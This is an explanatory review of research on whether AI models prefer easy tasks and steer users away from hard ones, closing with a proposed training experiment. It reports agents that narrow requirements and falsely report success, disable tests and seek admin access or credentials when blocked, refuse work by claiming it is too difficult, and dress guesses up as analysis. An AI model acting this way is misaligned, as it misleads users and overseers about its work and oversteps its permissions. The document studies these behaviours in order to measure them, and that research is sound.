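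## Which tasks do AI models choose when they are given a choice?

A model might tend to avoid hard tasks even when no one rewards it for success. Researchers look for such tendencies with forced-choice experiments, in which a fully trained model must pick one of two tasks. A "preference" here means only a stable tendency to choose one kind of task over another, and implies nothing about feelings.

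Many earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer. People's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from their real choices, and the same may be true of models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made each of 20 models name its choice on the first line of its reply and then start on that task. A model that picked the longer of two lists had to write the longer list. This is closer to steering, because an agent gains from choosing an easier task only if it then does that task instead of the hard one.

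Some models chose mostly based on the order in which the tasks appeared. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimated odds of picking the first of two equally attractive workplace tasks were 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed its effect from the preference scores.

### Short lists and long lists

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. The longer version always had twice as many items, and for most tasks the pairs ranged from 5 and 10 items to 80 and 160. Each model made 150 choices for each task, or 900 in all.

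A model might prefer short replies whatever the task, so Wang and colleagues measured the gap between tedious and creative work. For each model and task, they estimated how the chance of choosing the shorter list changed with its length in tokens, the small pieces of text a model writes. They averaged that chance over a range of lengths, then subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that chose the shorter list 70% of the time for tedious work and 40% for creative work would have a gap of 30 percentage points.

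Models usually chose the shorter list more often when the work was tedious, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models. The correlation between the difference and a standard index of capability was 0.83 among nine models that always reason before they answer. It was 0.58 among nine that don't, which could be due to chance. With other measures of capability, the first correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 and the second from 0.32 to 0.78, as expected with so few models.

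This is aversion to tedium rather than difficulty, because both lists in a trial contained the same kind of item. Converting 160 temperatures takes longer than converting 80, but no single conversion is harder. The study measured effort by the number of tokens a model wrote.

A longer list offers more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets 99% of conversions right would complete a list of 20 without error 82% of the time, and a list of 40 67% of the time. Only the tedious tasks had right answers, so a model that favoured tasks it could complete perfectly would also choose shorter lists mainly for tedious work. But more capable models had the wider gap, even though they probably make fewer mistakes of this kind and would gain less from a shorter list.

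Among the models that always reason, the more capable ones tended to choose shorter tedious lists but longer creative ones, so they weren't avoiding work in general. When Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" with a terminal and web search, the more capable models also used their tools more often and covered more topics.

### Questions with unwelcome answers

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer site Quora, and the researchers derived the rest from what models write when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred the derived questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked near the bottom.

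Wang and colleagues express these preferences in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. If one option is D points ahead of another, a model chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In a comparison of 514 questions on 15 features, a question scored 310 points lower if the asker would probably not welcome an honest answer, other features being equal. By the scoring formula, a model choosing between two questions that differed only in this way would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

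If an assistant's score came from users' ratings, this aversion to giving unwelcome answers would be close to case selection, since such answers tend to earn poor ratings. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on human approval caused the aversion, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to versions of the models from before that training. The size of the aversion is also uncertain. Each model judged for itself which answers would be unwelcome. Using the majority's judgment instead changed the scores for this feature more than for most others, but the aversion remained.

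The aversion could also affect honest advice. Users often don't want to hear "This can't be done", so a model that avoids unwelcome answers might attempt an infeasible request without warning them. That would be bad for users, but it is the opposite of discouraging them.

The study gives little sign that models avoid demanding questions, though neither of the following results measures difficulty directly. Models slightly preferred questions that seemed to come from a sophisticated asker, and the ChatGPT conversations described earlier showed that skilled users tend to bring more complex tasks. In a third experiment, which used realistic workplace tasks, models preferred professional, scientific and technical work to real estate and retail.

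### Do models prefer easier tasks?

Anthropic has measured this more directly in its system cards, the reports it publishes on tests of its new models. For the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, researchers gave models pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and asked them to complete the one they preferred. They based most tasks on real use, and another model rated each task's difficulty from 0 (a one-word lookup) to 10 (research-level work).

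Harder tasks tended to have higher preference scores. This correlation seemed to increase with model capability and was strongest for Mythos Preview among the models compared. Anthropic interprets this as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones, since the tasks rated as difficult were usually also novel and complex.

A model that prefers demanding tasks may still steer toward easier ones, because steering depends on the chance of success rather than on how demanding the task is. One of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks was to analyse the dilemma of an employee who had found a drug company hiding the results of a trial. Another was to describe its own nearest equivalent to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Both are demanding, but neither has a right answer that a grader could check. Repairing a large program may be just as demanding, but a grader can check whether the program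 works afterwards. A model could like demanding tasks that have no right answer and still learn to avoid those with a result that can be checked.

Mythos Preview's preferences also differed from its judgments about which tasks were most helpful. Its ranking of tasks changed little when the researchers reworded the question, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between most versions. When they asked it to choose the most helpful task instead, the correlation with its original ranking was only 0.48. In one case it chose designing an art experience about an animal's senses over designing a low-cost water filter, although it described the filter as more useful. An assistant that acted on such preferences in conversation might steer users towards tasks it found interesting, rather than easy ones, and so towards more elaborate projects than they wanted.

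Comparing different tasks can't separate the effects of difficulty and novelty, so Anthropic later wrote groups of tasks that differed only in difficulty. It measured how often models chose each version over a fixed set of other tasks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, every model's preference rose with difficulty at first and then fell. The models differed in how they treated the easiest and hardest versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a later result.

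| Model | Hardest tasks compared with easiest |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Preferred the easiest |
| Claude Opus 5 | No clear preference |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Clearly preferred the hardest |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Slight preference for harder tasks, but avoided the very hardest more than Mythos 5 did |

Mythos 5.1 outperforms Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's capability tests but has a slightly weaker preference for hard tasks. So the first card's finding that preference for difficulty increases with capability doesn't hold for every later model.

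A model that aimed only to maximize its success rate would prefer the easiest tasks, and none of these models did. The drop in preference for the hardest tasks fits an incentive to avoid failure, but it also has innocent explanations. For example, a model that can judge its own limits might reasonably pass over the hardest task for one it can do well. These results also cover only one company's models, which the company tested itself.

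A model may choose a hard task and still not finish it. Anthropic describes rare cases in training in which Mythos Preview gave up and returned an empty answer.

### Do preferences change what a model does?

A preference would matter little to users if it appeared only when a model was offered a choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether preferences also affect behavior in other settings. They first had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, they then tested whether each model treated users differently depending on which recipient was involved.

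When a user asked which of two recipients to support, all five models tended to recommend the one they had ranked higher. The correlations between their preference scores and advice scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they had ranked lower. The user acknowledged in the message that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to give their own view.

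The models' preferences had small and inconsistent effects on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

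The researchers also tried longer tasks that required tools, 53 from a test of general assistants and 16 hacking exercises. They found no effect of preference on success in either set, but they compared only ten recipients for each model, so they could have missed a small effect.

Three of the models in the study sometimes refused the reading questions or gave no clear answer. Two of them did so slightly more often on questions that they found harder when no donation was at stake, but the correlations between failing to answer and accuracy were only −0.09 and −0.06, where 0 would mean no relationship. This resembles case selection, but some of the hard questions may have been ambiguous, and "impossible question" was one of the reasons the models gave.

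The reasons models gave for refusing weren't always reliable. When the money would go to a recipient it liked less, one model was more likely to object that answering would be cheating, although the task was otherwise the same. A user who saw only one such refusal couldn't tell that the recipient mattered. An assistant that turned down hard requests could likewise give reasons unrelated to difficulty.

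In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested more directly whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, the researchers described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

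Language model judges compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. Offering an outcome that the model preferred more strongly didn't improve the entries either.

The models could have done better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard, the entries won 76.8% of the time, with clear gains in 25 of the 28 combinations. Just calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. Entries whose success would fund something harmful did worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome.

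Together, the two studies found that preferences strongly affected advice but had little effect on effort. Discouragement and substitution work mainly through what an assistant tells the user, while parking means making less effort. A model with a preference for easy tasks might therefore be more likely to recommend a simpler project than to do a hard one badly. This inference is tentative because the preferences in both studies concerned who or what would benefit, not which task to do. A model might be indifferent to where prize money goes and still put less effort into a task it tends to avoid.

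Zhou and Ackerman promised an outcome in the prompt and left the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model whether or not it would choose the reward when given options, so their result also doesn't show that rewards in training fail to change behaviour.

### A preference inside the model

Preferences might have no single source in a model, or they might depend on something that researchers can measure and change. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found evidence for the second possibility in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They first gave each task a preference score based on the model's choices between pairs. They then looked for a simple formula that would predict the score from the model's internal state after it had read the task:

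predicted score = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of numbers that makes up the internal state, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector. On tasks they had not used to find w, the predicted scores correlated with the actual scores at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

A formula can predict choices without reflecting their cause, so the researchers also tested whether changing the vector changed Gemma's choices. While Gemma read two tasks, they added a multiple of the vector to its internal representation of one and subtracted the same amount from the other. At the strongest settings, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time and the task with the subtracted vector about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Researchers usually call this technique steering, which is unrelated to steering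 users.

Instructions in the prompt could change the preferences. Telling a model that it adored cheese raised the predicted scores of tasks about cheese. When the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, its internal scores were higher for harmful tasks than for harmless ones, reversing the usual order. An assistant's choices in a standard test may therefore differ from its choices under a company's own instructions.

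Gilg and colleagues grouped their tasks by topic and harmfulness, not by difficulty. But a similar measurement could show whether a model's internal score for a task falls as the model becomes less likely to succeed at it, even when the model is not offered a choice of tasks.

### From a menu to a conversation

A forced choice makes it easy to avoid a task, because the experimenter supplies the alternative, the model has to reject one of the two, and nobody objects. In ordinary use, a person asks for one thing, and the assistant would have to suggest an easier task unprompted. A model might never do this even if it picks the easier task when offered two, and it might do it despite liking hard tasks if training had rewarded such suggestions.

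None of these studies varied the reward used in training, so they can't show whether rewarding success makes models favour easier tasks. In much of today's training, the developer assigns each task, so any such effect would have to be indirect. Wang and colleagues think many of the preferences they found are unintended side effects.

Even an accidental preference for easier tasks could make steering easier to learn. If a model already tends to recommend the kinds of task it prefers, and those happen to be easier to complete, it may redirect users to them more often. A reward for success would then have more chances to reinforce such replies.

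## Do AI agents narrow, hand back or abandon hard requests?

Agents sometimes deliver less than a user asked for, and users have reported that one model stopped partway and called the task too difficult. But when a task can't go forward without outside help, agents more often continue too long than stop too early. None of the studies below varied the reward used in training, so they can't show whether rewarding success caused these behaviors. An agent may also do less than asked because it lacks the skill, misreads the request or follows an instruction.

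### Settling for less than the requirement

In specification satisficing, a close relative of substitution, an agent chooses a design that fails a requirement over one that meets it because of a belief that doesn't follow from the task description.

*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* traces the agent's reasoning in the earlier example of a repair function. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The function had to repair failed fields "while preserving structured fields". The agent gave up its first design because that design would have lost the original error for any field the new data didn't cover, though nobody had asked it to keep those errors. It decided instead to merge all the old and new data, which could overwrite good fields, and reasoned that this was "arguably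 not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The program failed two of its 69 tests, so the whole task counted as a failure.

When the researchers asked about the choice before the agent wrote any code, it called merging the "simplest implementation", so ease was one of its reasons. But the agent was able to do what was required. When prompted to check the requirement again, it wrote a version that kept the errors, preserved the good fields and passed all 69 tests.

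To see how common such choices are, the researchers gave the agent 113 long programming tasks. Just before it began to write code, they asked it where it had concluded it could handle a requirement differently from what the task stated. The agent reported at least one case of satisficing in 61 tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna and in 105 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table counts the cases by the agent's reason.

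| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| It can be read another way | 36 | 77 |
| Some situations it covers won't arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| It conflicts with another requirement | 13 | 23 |

Ignoring some situations and settling for a weaker version both make the task smaller, and together they account for 46% of Luna's cases and 56% of DeepSeek's. These figures come from the agents' own reports, some of which the question may have prompted. In some cases the agent was still undecided, and nobody checked whether each choice led to code that broke the requirement.

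Luna's results don't suggest that it narrowed requirements to escape hard tasks. If it had, its reports of satisficing should have come mainly from tasks it usually fails. Without the extra questions, Luna completed 47.1% of the tasks in which it had reported satisficing and 40.9% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek had too few tasks without such a report to compare. These figures can't rule out that agents drop the hardest requirement within each task.

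The researchers' remedy, SATISFIX, has two steps. It first asks the agent to advise the task's writers on where their description might need to change, so the agent can report departing from the description without admitting a mistake. It then tells the agent that the description stands and asks it to check each reported choice against the description before finishing the work. Luna's success rate rose from 44.3% to 50.2%, and DeepSeek's from 53.3% to 57.1%.

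In single runs with Luna, the full SATISFIX method succeeded on 49.6% of tasks, compared with 43.4% for the unmodified agent. Asking the agent about departures directly, without the advisory role, also gave 43.4%, and asking it to look for mistakes in its plan gave 44.2%. More effort alone doesn't explain the gain, because a standard method of repeated self-review took more steps than SATISFIX but gained only two points. Limited ability can't account for every failure, since the same model did better after reopening its choices.

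The paper distinguishes satisficing from exploiting a reward, because the agent can't see whether its choice will pass the hidden tests. But the agent could have learned to satisfice during training if the tests used there often missed requirements. More thorough tests would discourage this, as the failed cattrs task shows.

### Shortcuts and plain mistakes

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, found cruder shortcuts when agents managed a fictional company's orders, stock and staff leave through its business software. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now well behind the best models. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, but results got worse as the researchers added constraints.

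One task allowed purchases only from American vendors. The software had a field for each vendor's country, but the agent wrote a filter that accepted vendors with words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in their names. In another task, the agent ignored a rule that an employee's days off had to be consecutive. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had followed the rules.

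An agent that is asked for American vendors and returns vendors with American-sounding names has answered an easier question. Limited ability could explain this, because the agent had little documentation and had to work out the software for itself. Ivanov and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the software returns an error when a command is badly formed but usually not when an order breaks company policy. Training on code also rewards programs that run and pass their tests, so a model may learn to treat a task as finished once its program works. If so, rewarding success would be part of the cause, but the researchers didn't test this.

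An agent that has misunderstood a problem can also produce an incomplete repair that looks, to someone who sees only the repair, as if the agent chose an easier task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 500 real software bugs and found 55 that no agent had fixed. Twelve of these needed only a small change to one file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but fixed none of the bugs. In one case, it tried to stop a value from changing, while the correct repair let the value change and kept the program from storing the result.

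### Carrying on when stuck

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents recognise when they need help. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable software repairs and breaks something in the agent's working environment. Six of the twelve faults require outside help, such as a source folder the agent has no permission to change. Three let the agent write its repair but not test it, and two clear up after a retry. In the last condition, the reported bug is already gone. The researchers tested eight model configurations over a total of 19,371 runs, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

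They also set rules for how much evidence an agent needs before it has good reason to stop. With a locked folder, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and seen evidence that it can't change the permissions. Stopping before this point counts as a premature handoff, and continuing after it counts as over-persisting.

When the fault required outside help, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs but still used up their budget in 33.5%. They usually had the evidence after seven or eight steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had found by the fifth step that it couldn't change the folder. It then tried to gain administrator access and read protected credentials, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps. Agents handed off too early in only 1.34% of runs.

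Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions to use it for lasting faults they couldn't fix themselves. Calling the tool ended the run and filed a ticket describing the problem. Among runs with enough evidence, the share that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Attempts at unsafe workarounds, such as guessing passwords or weakening tests, fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so the original setup hadn't forced them to continue. The agents received the tool and the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

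The models differed greatly on faults that required outside help:

| Model | Reached the limit without the tool | Reached the limit with the tool | Asked for help when it had the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
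| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. This is plausible when the task is fixed, because stopping brings no reward and another attempt might succeed. It also fits the earlier analysis, in which steering increases reward only if the agent can change the task or keep it out of the score. But the researchers didn't compare training methods. OpenAI presumably rewards completed tasks too, yet the two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit, so this kind of training doesn't always produce over-persistence.

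#### Needless requests for help

Agents given a tool for handing work back might use it too often. On faults that required outside help, premature handoffs fell from 1.34% to 0.85% with the tool. But when a fault blocked the agent's first two commands and then cleared up, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair in ten of 816 runs, although trying again would have restored its access. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten, about 9% of its runs with this fault. Its success rate across both temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

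These transfers to a human are needless, but a reward for success isn't the only possible explanation. The temporary fault began with the same error message as a permanent one, and Terra had instructions to hand permanent faults to a human. It may have mistaken the temporary fault for a permanent one, or followed the instructions too quickly.

ImpasseBench is better evidence about impossible tasks than about hard ones. Steering means avoiding work that the agent might have completed, so the results on the original repairs, with no fault added, are more relevant. On those repairs, the tool changed the models' success rates by between −3.9 and +3.9 percentage points, with an average of +0.5, so the agents evidently didn't use it much to avoid repairs they could have completed. But the researchers added the tool only for the test, so the agents had no chance to learn to use it that way. An agent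 trained with such a tool might use it differently if a handed-back task no longer counted against its score.

Asking for help can also lead to more completed work. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder 30B a monitor that detected telltale errors and reminded the agent to review its options. When the agent asked for help, the researchers removed the fault and let it continue. With the monitor, the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of blocked repairs it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Rewarding justified requests for help would therefore not necessarily reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

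### Reports of a model giving up

The most direct reports of an agent abandoning work as too hard come from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. Several users said that the model gave up, claiming that the task was too difficult and that it didn't wish to continue, and kept refusing even after several more exchanges. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's apparent emotions didn't pick up these cases, but users reported them often enough that the company thinks they may be more than isolated incidents.

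The company gives no count and doesn't describe the tasks. The model was right to stop if it couldn't have completed them, but if it could have completed some, its claims of difficulty may have discouraged users who would have been better off insisting. A false claim of difficulty could also be an honest mistake, like the overestimates of time described earlier.

Refusing a task would raise a model's reward if the scorer left refused tasks out, but not if it counted them as failures. Leaving them out gives the model the same incentive that led the coding assistant Composer to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Anthropic doesn't state in its account which rule applied to Mythos Preview.

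Most feedback on the final version of the same model described the opposite behavior. Anthropic says the clearest theme was that the model kept attempting tasks despite obstacles that warranted human help. In one case, the tool it needed to answer a simple question returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, including elaborate tricks such as trying to send the output as file names.

A model that keeps trying can also end up switching to an easier problem. In another case, the model had to prove an inequality that was unprovable as written. It soon noticed that the problem left out necessary information, but it tried to find a real proof anyway. After repeated failures, it set some of the variables to zero, which reduced the problem to a trivial case. It went over this approach 56 times and then confidently presented a final proof, which was wrong. A pattern of internal activity that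 Anthropic associates with desperation rose during the failed attempts and dropped when the model settled on the trivial case, though a single transcript can't show that the pattern caused the switch.

#### Later models

Outside users who tried Claude Opus 5 before its release noticed that it sometimes did less than they asked. Anthropic says the model investigated some requests too little and didn't always complete its instructions. The cause could be the difficulty of the tasks, but it could equally be the aversion to tedious work described in the previous section.

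Anthropic also used AI tools to review about 1.5 million of Opus 5's training episodes. In some, the model blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task done anyway. In others, it reinterpreted a problem that it thought contained a typo, without saying so. When it couldn't properly see a visual puzzle, it guessed the answer and presented the guess as the result of analysis. An agent that blames its environment without good reason may lead a user to accept unfinished work. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or whether those tasks were unusually hard.

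Opus 5 also frequently did too much. On programming tasks it added repairs, tests and new files that the user hadn't requested, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid work. The review found very few cases in which it repeated the same failed action many times.

It is unclear whether later models still give up and claim difficulty. The summary of early users' feedback on Opus 5 doesn't list this behaviour, but neither does the one for Mythos Preview, even though that model's system card includes reports of it in a discussion of the model's apparent emotions. Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no deliberate underperformance, and that the rare unwanted actions it found were aimed at completing the user's task. Such monitoring might not flag a model that openly declined a task as too hard.

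### Agents paid per resolved conversation

A company that buys a customer-service agent may pay the vendor for each conversation the agent resolves. Whether this kind of outcome-based contract encourages steering toward easier tasks depends on its terms.

Suppose a vendor charges $1 per resolved conversation, and its agent resolves 90% of easy conversations and 30% of hard ones. A hard conversation then earns the vendor $0.30 on average. If the computing for it costs $0.40, the vendor does better by passing it to the client's staff immediately. This transfer would be case selection, but it could also save the customer from wasting time with an agent that is likely to fail.

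The definition of a resolved conversation matters as much as the price. If a conversation counts as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a person, an agent could earn the fee by giving a discouraging answer. If half the customers with hard problems gave up after such an answer, the agent would bring in $0.50 per hard conversation. An honest attempt would bring in $0.30 if everyone it failed to help asked for a person. Paying only when the customer confirms the problem is solved would remove this advantage, but the vendor would earn nothing from satisfied customers who left without replying.

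A vendor's resolution rate can also hide which cases its agent handled. Suppose 1,000 people contact a company, 600 reach the agent, and it resolves 420 of their problems. The vendor can report a 70% success rate, although the agent resolved only 42% of all the problems. If the company chose which conversations to send to the agent, it may have had good reason to send the easy ones. If the vendor's software chose, the rate could be high because the software selected easier cases. Someone independent of the vendor would need to compare the difficulty of the 600 conversations with that of the other 400 to find out.

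The fee goes to the vendor, so it affects the model only through the vendor's decisions. The vendor might train the model to maximise resolutions as the contract defines them, or keep whichever version has the highest resolution rate. It might instead instruct the agent to transfer certain kinds of request. In that case, the agent would hand back hard conversations without having learned to do so from a reward.

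## How could steering be tested in an AI assistant?

In the experiment proposed below, an assistant could talk a user into an easier task and be rewarded for completing it. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Researchers would train copies of one model, varying only which request the grader scores and whether the assistant can talk the user out of the original request.

### A proposed experiment

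The researchers would first write a few thousand requests, each with an easier version that meets part of the same need. For example, a customer might want an airline to rebook a family of five onto one flight, but could settle for two flights. A program must be able to check whether the assistant has completed either version. The simulated user gets a card with a fixed goal and what each version is worth to them. The grader also sees this card, but the assistant does not. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* used a similar arrangement, in which the language models that scored each conversation were given the user's underlying aim and the assistant had to infer it.

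The next step is to measure how hard each request is without relying on what the assistant tells the user. The untrained model would attempt each original request many times, with a user who never changes the request, and the model's success rate would be the measure of difficulty. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted customer-service tasks in a similar way, by one assistant's average success across many simulated users.

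One attempt at each request would be far too few. In *LOGIGEN*, one trained agent completed 81.6% of retail tasks when it had one attempt at each, but it succeeded four times out of four on only 56.1%. The two figures would be equal if the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, so it must have solved many tasks only some of the time. The result of a single attempt at such a task depends on chance. With 50 attempts, the estimate for a request with a true success rate of 30% would typically be off by about 6 points.

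Researchers might call a request hard if the model completes it 10% to 50% of the time, and easy if it does so at least 85% of the time. Requests it never completes belong in a separate group, because advising against them is usually honest. A few requests will look hard only because the model was unlucky, so the analysis should use success rates from a second batch of attempts.

The researchers also have to control how readily the user gives in. A prompt telling the simulated user to be easily persuaded might also change what that user knows or wants. Bao and colleagues avoided a similar problem by altering the simulated user's replies only after it had written them. In this test, a separate model would flag the first message in which the assistant discourages the request or offers something easier. A persuadable user would then give in at random half the time, accepting the easier version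 or, if the assistant offered none, dropping the request. An immovable user would always repeat the original request.

Finally, the researchers would train four copies of the model by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of grader and user. One grader scores the original request, and the other scores the user's final request. Both graders give a dropped request zero reward. The table shows how redirecting the user affects the average reward for a hard request, using the worked example's success rates of 30% and 90%.

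| | Persuadable user | Immovable user |
|---|---|---|
| Original request graded | Falls from 0.30 to 0.15 | Stays at 0.30 |
| Revised request graded | Rises from 0.30 to 0.60 | Stays at 0.30 |

If reward causes steering, steering should increase mainly in the copy trained with persuadable users and graded on the revised request, and mainly on hard requests. With immovable users, both graders always score the same request, so the two copies trained with these users receive the same training apart from chance. A large difference between those copies would suggest chance variation or a faulty grader.

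After training, every copy would face the same new requests and the same persuadable users. A different language model should play these users, because some learned habits work only on the simulated user from training.

If no copy steered, it might be because none ever tried a redirection that worked. The researchers should therefore count how often redirecting earned a reward during training. They could also train a fifth copy that starts with a few examples of successful redirection, to check that training can reinforce the habit and that their measures detect it.

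### What to measure

The main measure is the share of original requests still standing at the end of the conversation, which means that the user has neither dropped nor changed them. Researchers would calculate it separately for hard and easy requests. The remainder is the drop rate. These invented figures show the expected pattern:

| Copy | Drop rate, hard requests | Drop rate, easy requests | Gap |
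|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Original request graded, persuadable user | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Original request graded, immovable user | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Revised request graded, immovable user | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Revised request graded, persuadable user | 45% | 8% | 37 points |

The test statistic is the grader's effect with persuadable users minus its effect with immovable users, or (37 − 8) − (15 − 15) = 29 points. Compared with the untrained copy, revised-request grading widened the gap by 22 points, and original-request grading narrowed it by 7.

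A second measure is reported success minus assigned success. In the worked example, this difference rose from zero to 22.5 points when the assistant talked users out of 25 hard requests. Reported success alone would be misleading because it also rises when an assistant gets better at its work. Assigned success on hard requests can also reveal parking, which the drop rate doesn't count because a parked request hasn't been dropped.

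The third measure tests whether the assistant exaggerates difficulty. The simulated user asks how likely the assistant is to complete the request. In a separate branch of the same conversation, the user insists, and the assistant has to attempt the request several times. The score is the assistant's stated chance of success minus its actual success rate. An assistant that gives itself a 10% chance and succeeds 30% of the time scores −20 percentage points.

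A negative score doesn't prove steering, since AI agents have overestimated how long tasks would take even when they had no user to discourage. The researchers should look for scores that become more negative during training, especially on hard requests in the copy with an incentive to steer. Steering is also possible with a score near zero. The assistant may mention easier options only when that increases its reward, or it may make little effort when the user insists, so that its pessimism looks accurate. To check for low effort, the researchers could compare the assistant's success rate with that of the copy trained on original requests.

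### How many conversations and training runs?

Suppose the drop rate for hard requests is about 20%, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two arms of the experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of conversations they need in each arm is about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 1,024,

where p is the drop rate and d is the difference. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and the 2 from the sampling error in both arms. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many conversations.

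The full comparison includes sampling error from four arms, which doubles the required sample to about 2,048 hard requests per arm. The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. Eight conversations about one request provide less information than eight about different requests, so adding new requests is better than repeating the same ones.

Training results also vary by chance. When Bao and colleagues trained one configuration three times, the success rates differed by as much as 6.1 points, more than the 5-point difference in the calculation. A range of 6.1 among three runs suggests a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. If drop rates varied as much, the researchers would need about 16 × 3.6² / 5² ≈ 8 training runs per arm to detect a 5-point difference between two arms, and about 17 for the full comparison. Extra test conversations can't replace these runs, because they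 only measure each trained copy more precisely. With three runs per arm, the full comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 12 points, which would be enough if steering were as strong as in the invented figures.

### Testing a deployed assistant

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial assistant, but they can compare its behaviour before and after a training change. As in the audits of schools, they would send matched pairs of requests. Each pair should be worth the same to the user and differ only in difficulty. For example, two users might want the same sales table, one from a tidy file and the other from a file of the same length in which some columns have shifted.

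The researchers would count replies that discourage the request or suggest something smaller. Suppose these rise from 20% to 28% of replies to hard requests and from 5% to 6% of replies to easy ones. The increase specific to hard requests is 8 − 1 = 7 points. A more cautious tone might raise both rates by the same proportion rather than the same number of points, so the researchers should also compare the proportional increases, which here are 40% for hard requests and 20% for easy ones. Detecting a 5-point increase specific to hard requests would take about 1,300 hard and 1,300 easy requests for each version of the assistant.

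The test should also include a user who insists that both versions attempt the requests. If the new version completes more hard requests but also discourages more of them, a realistic view of its own limits can't explain the change. The test still can't identify the cause, since companies often change several things between versions.

Developers can also use real conversations. OpenAI describes a method that removes the old model's reply from a recent conversation and has a new model write a replacement. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that this covers ordinary use better than specially written prompts. A developer could sort the conversations by difficulty and compare how often each model discourages the user. Outside researchers rarely have such data, but OpenAI has studied whether they could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations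 that users agreed to share.

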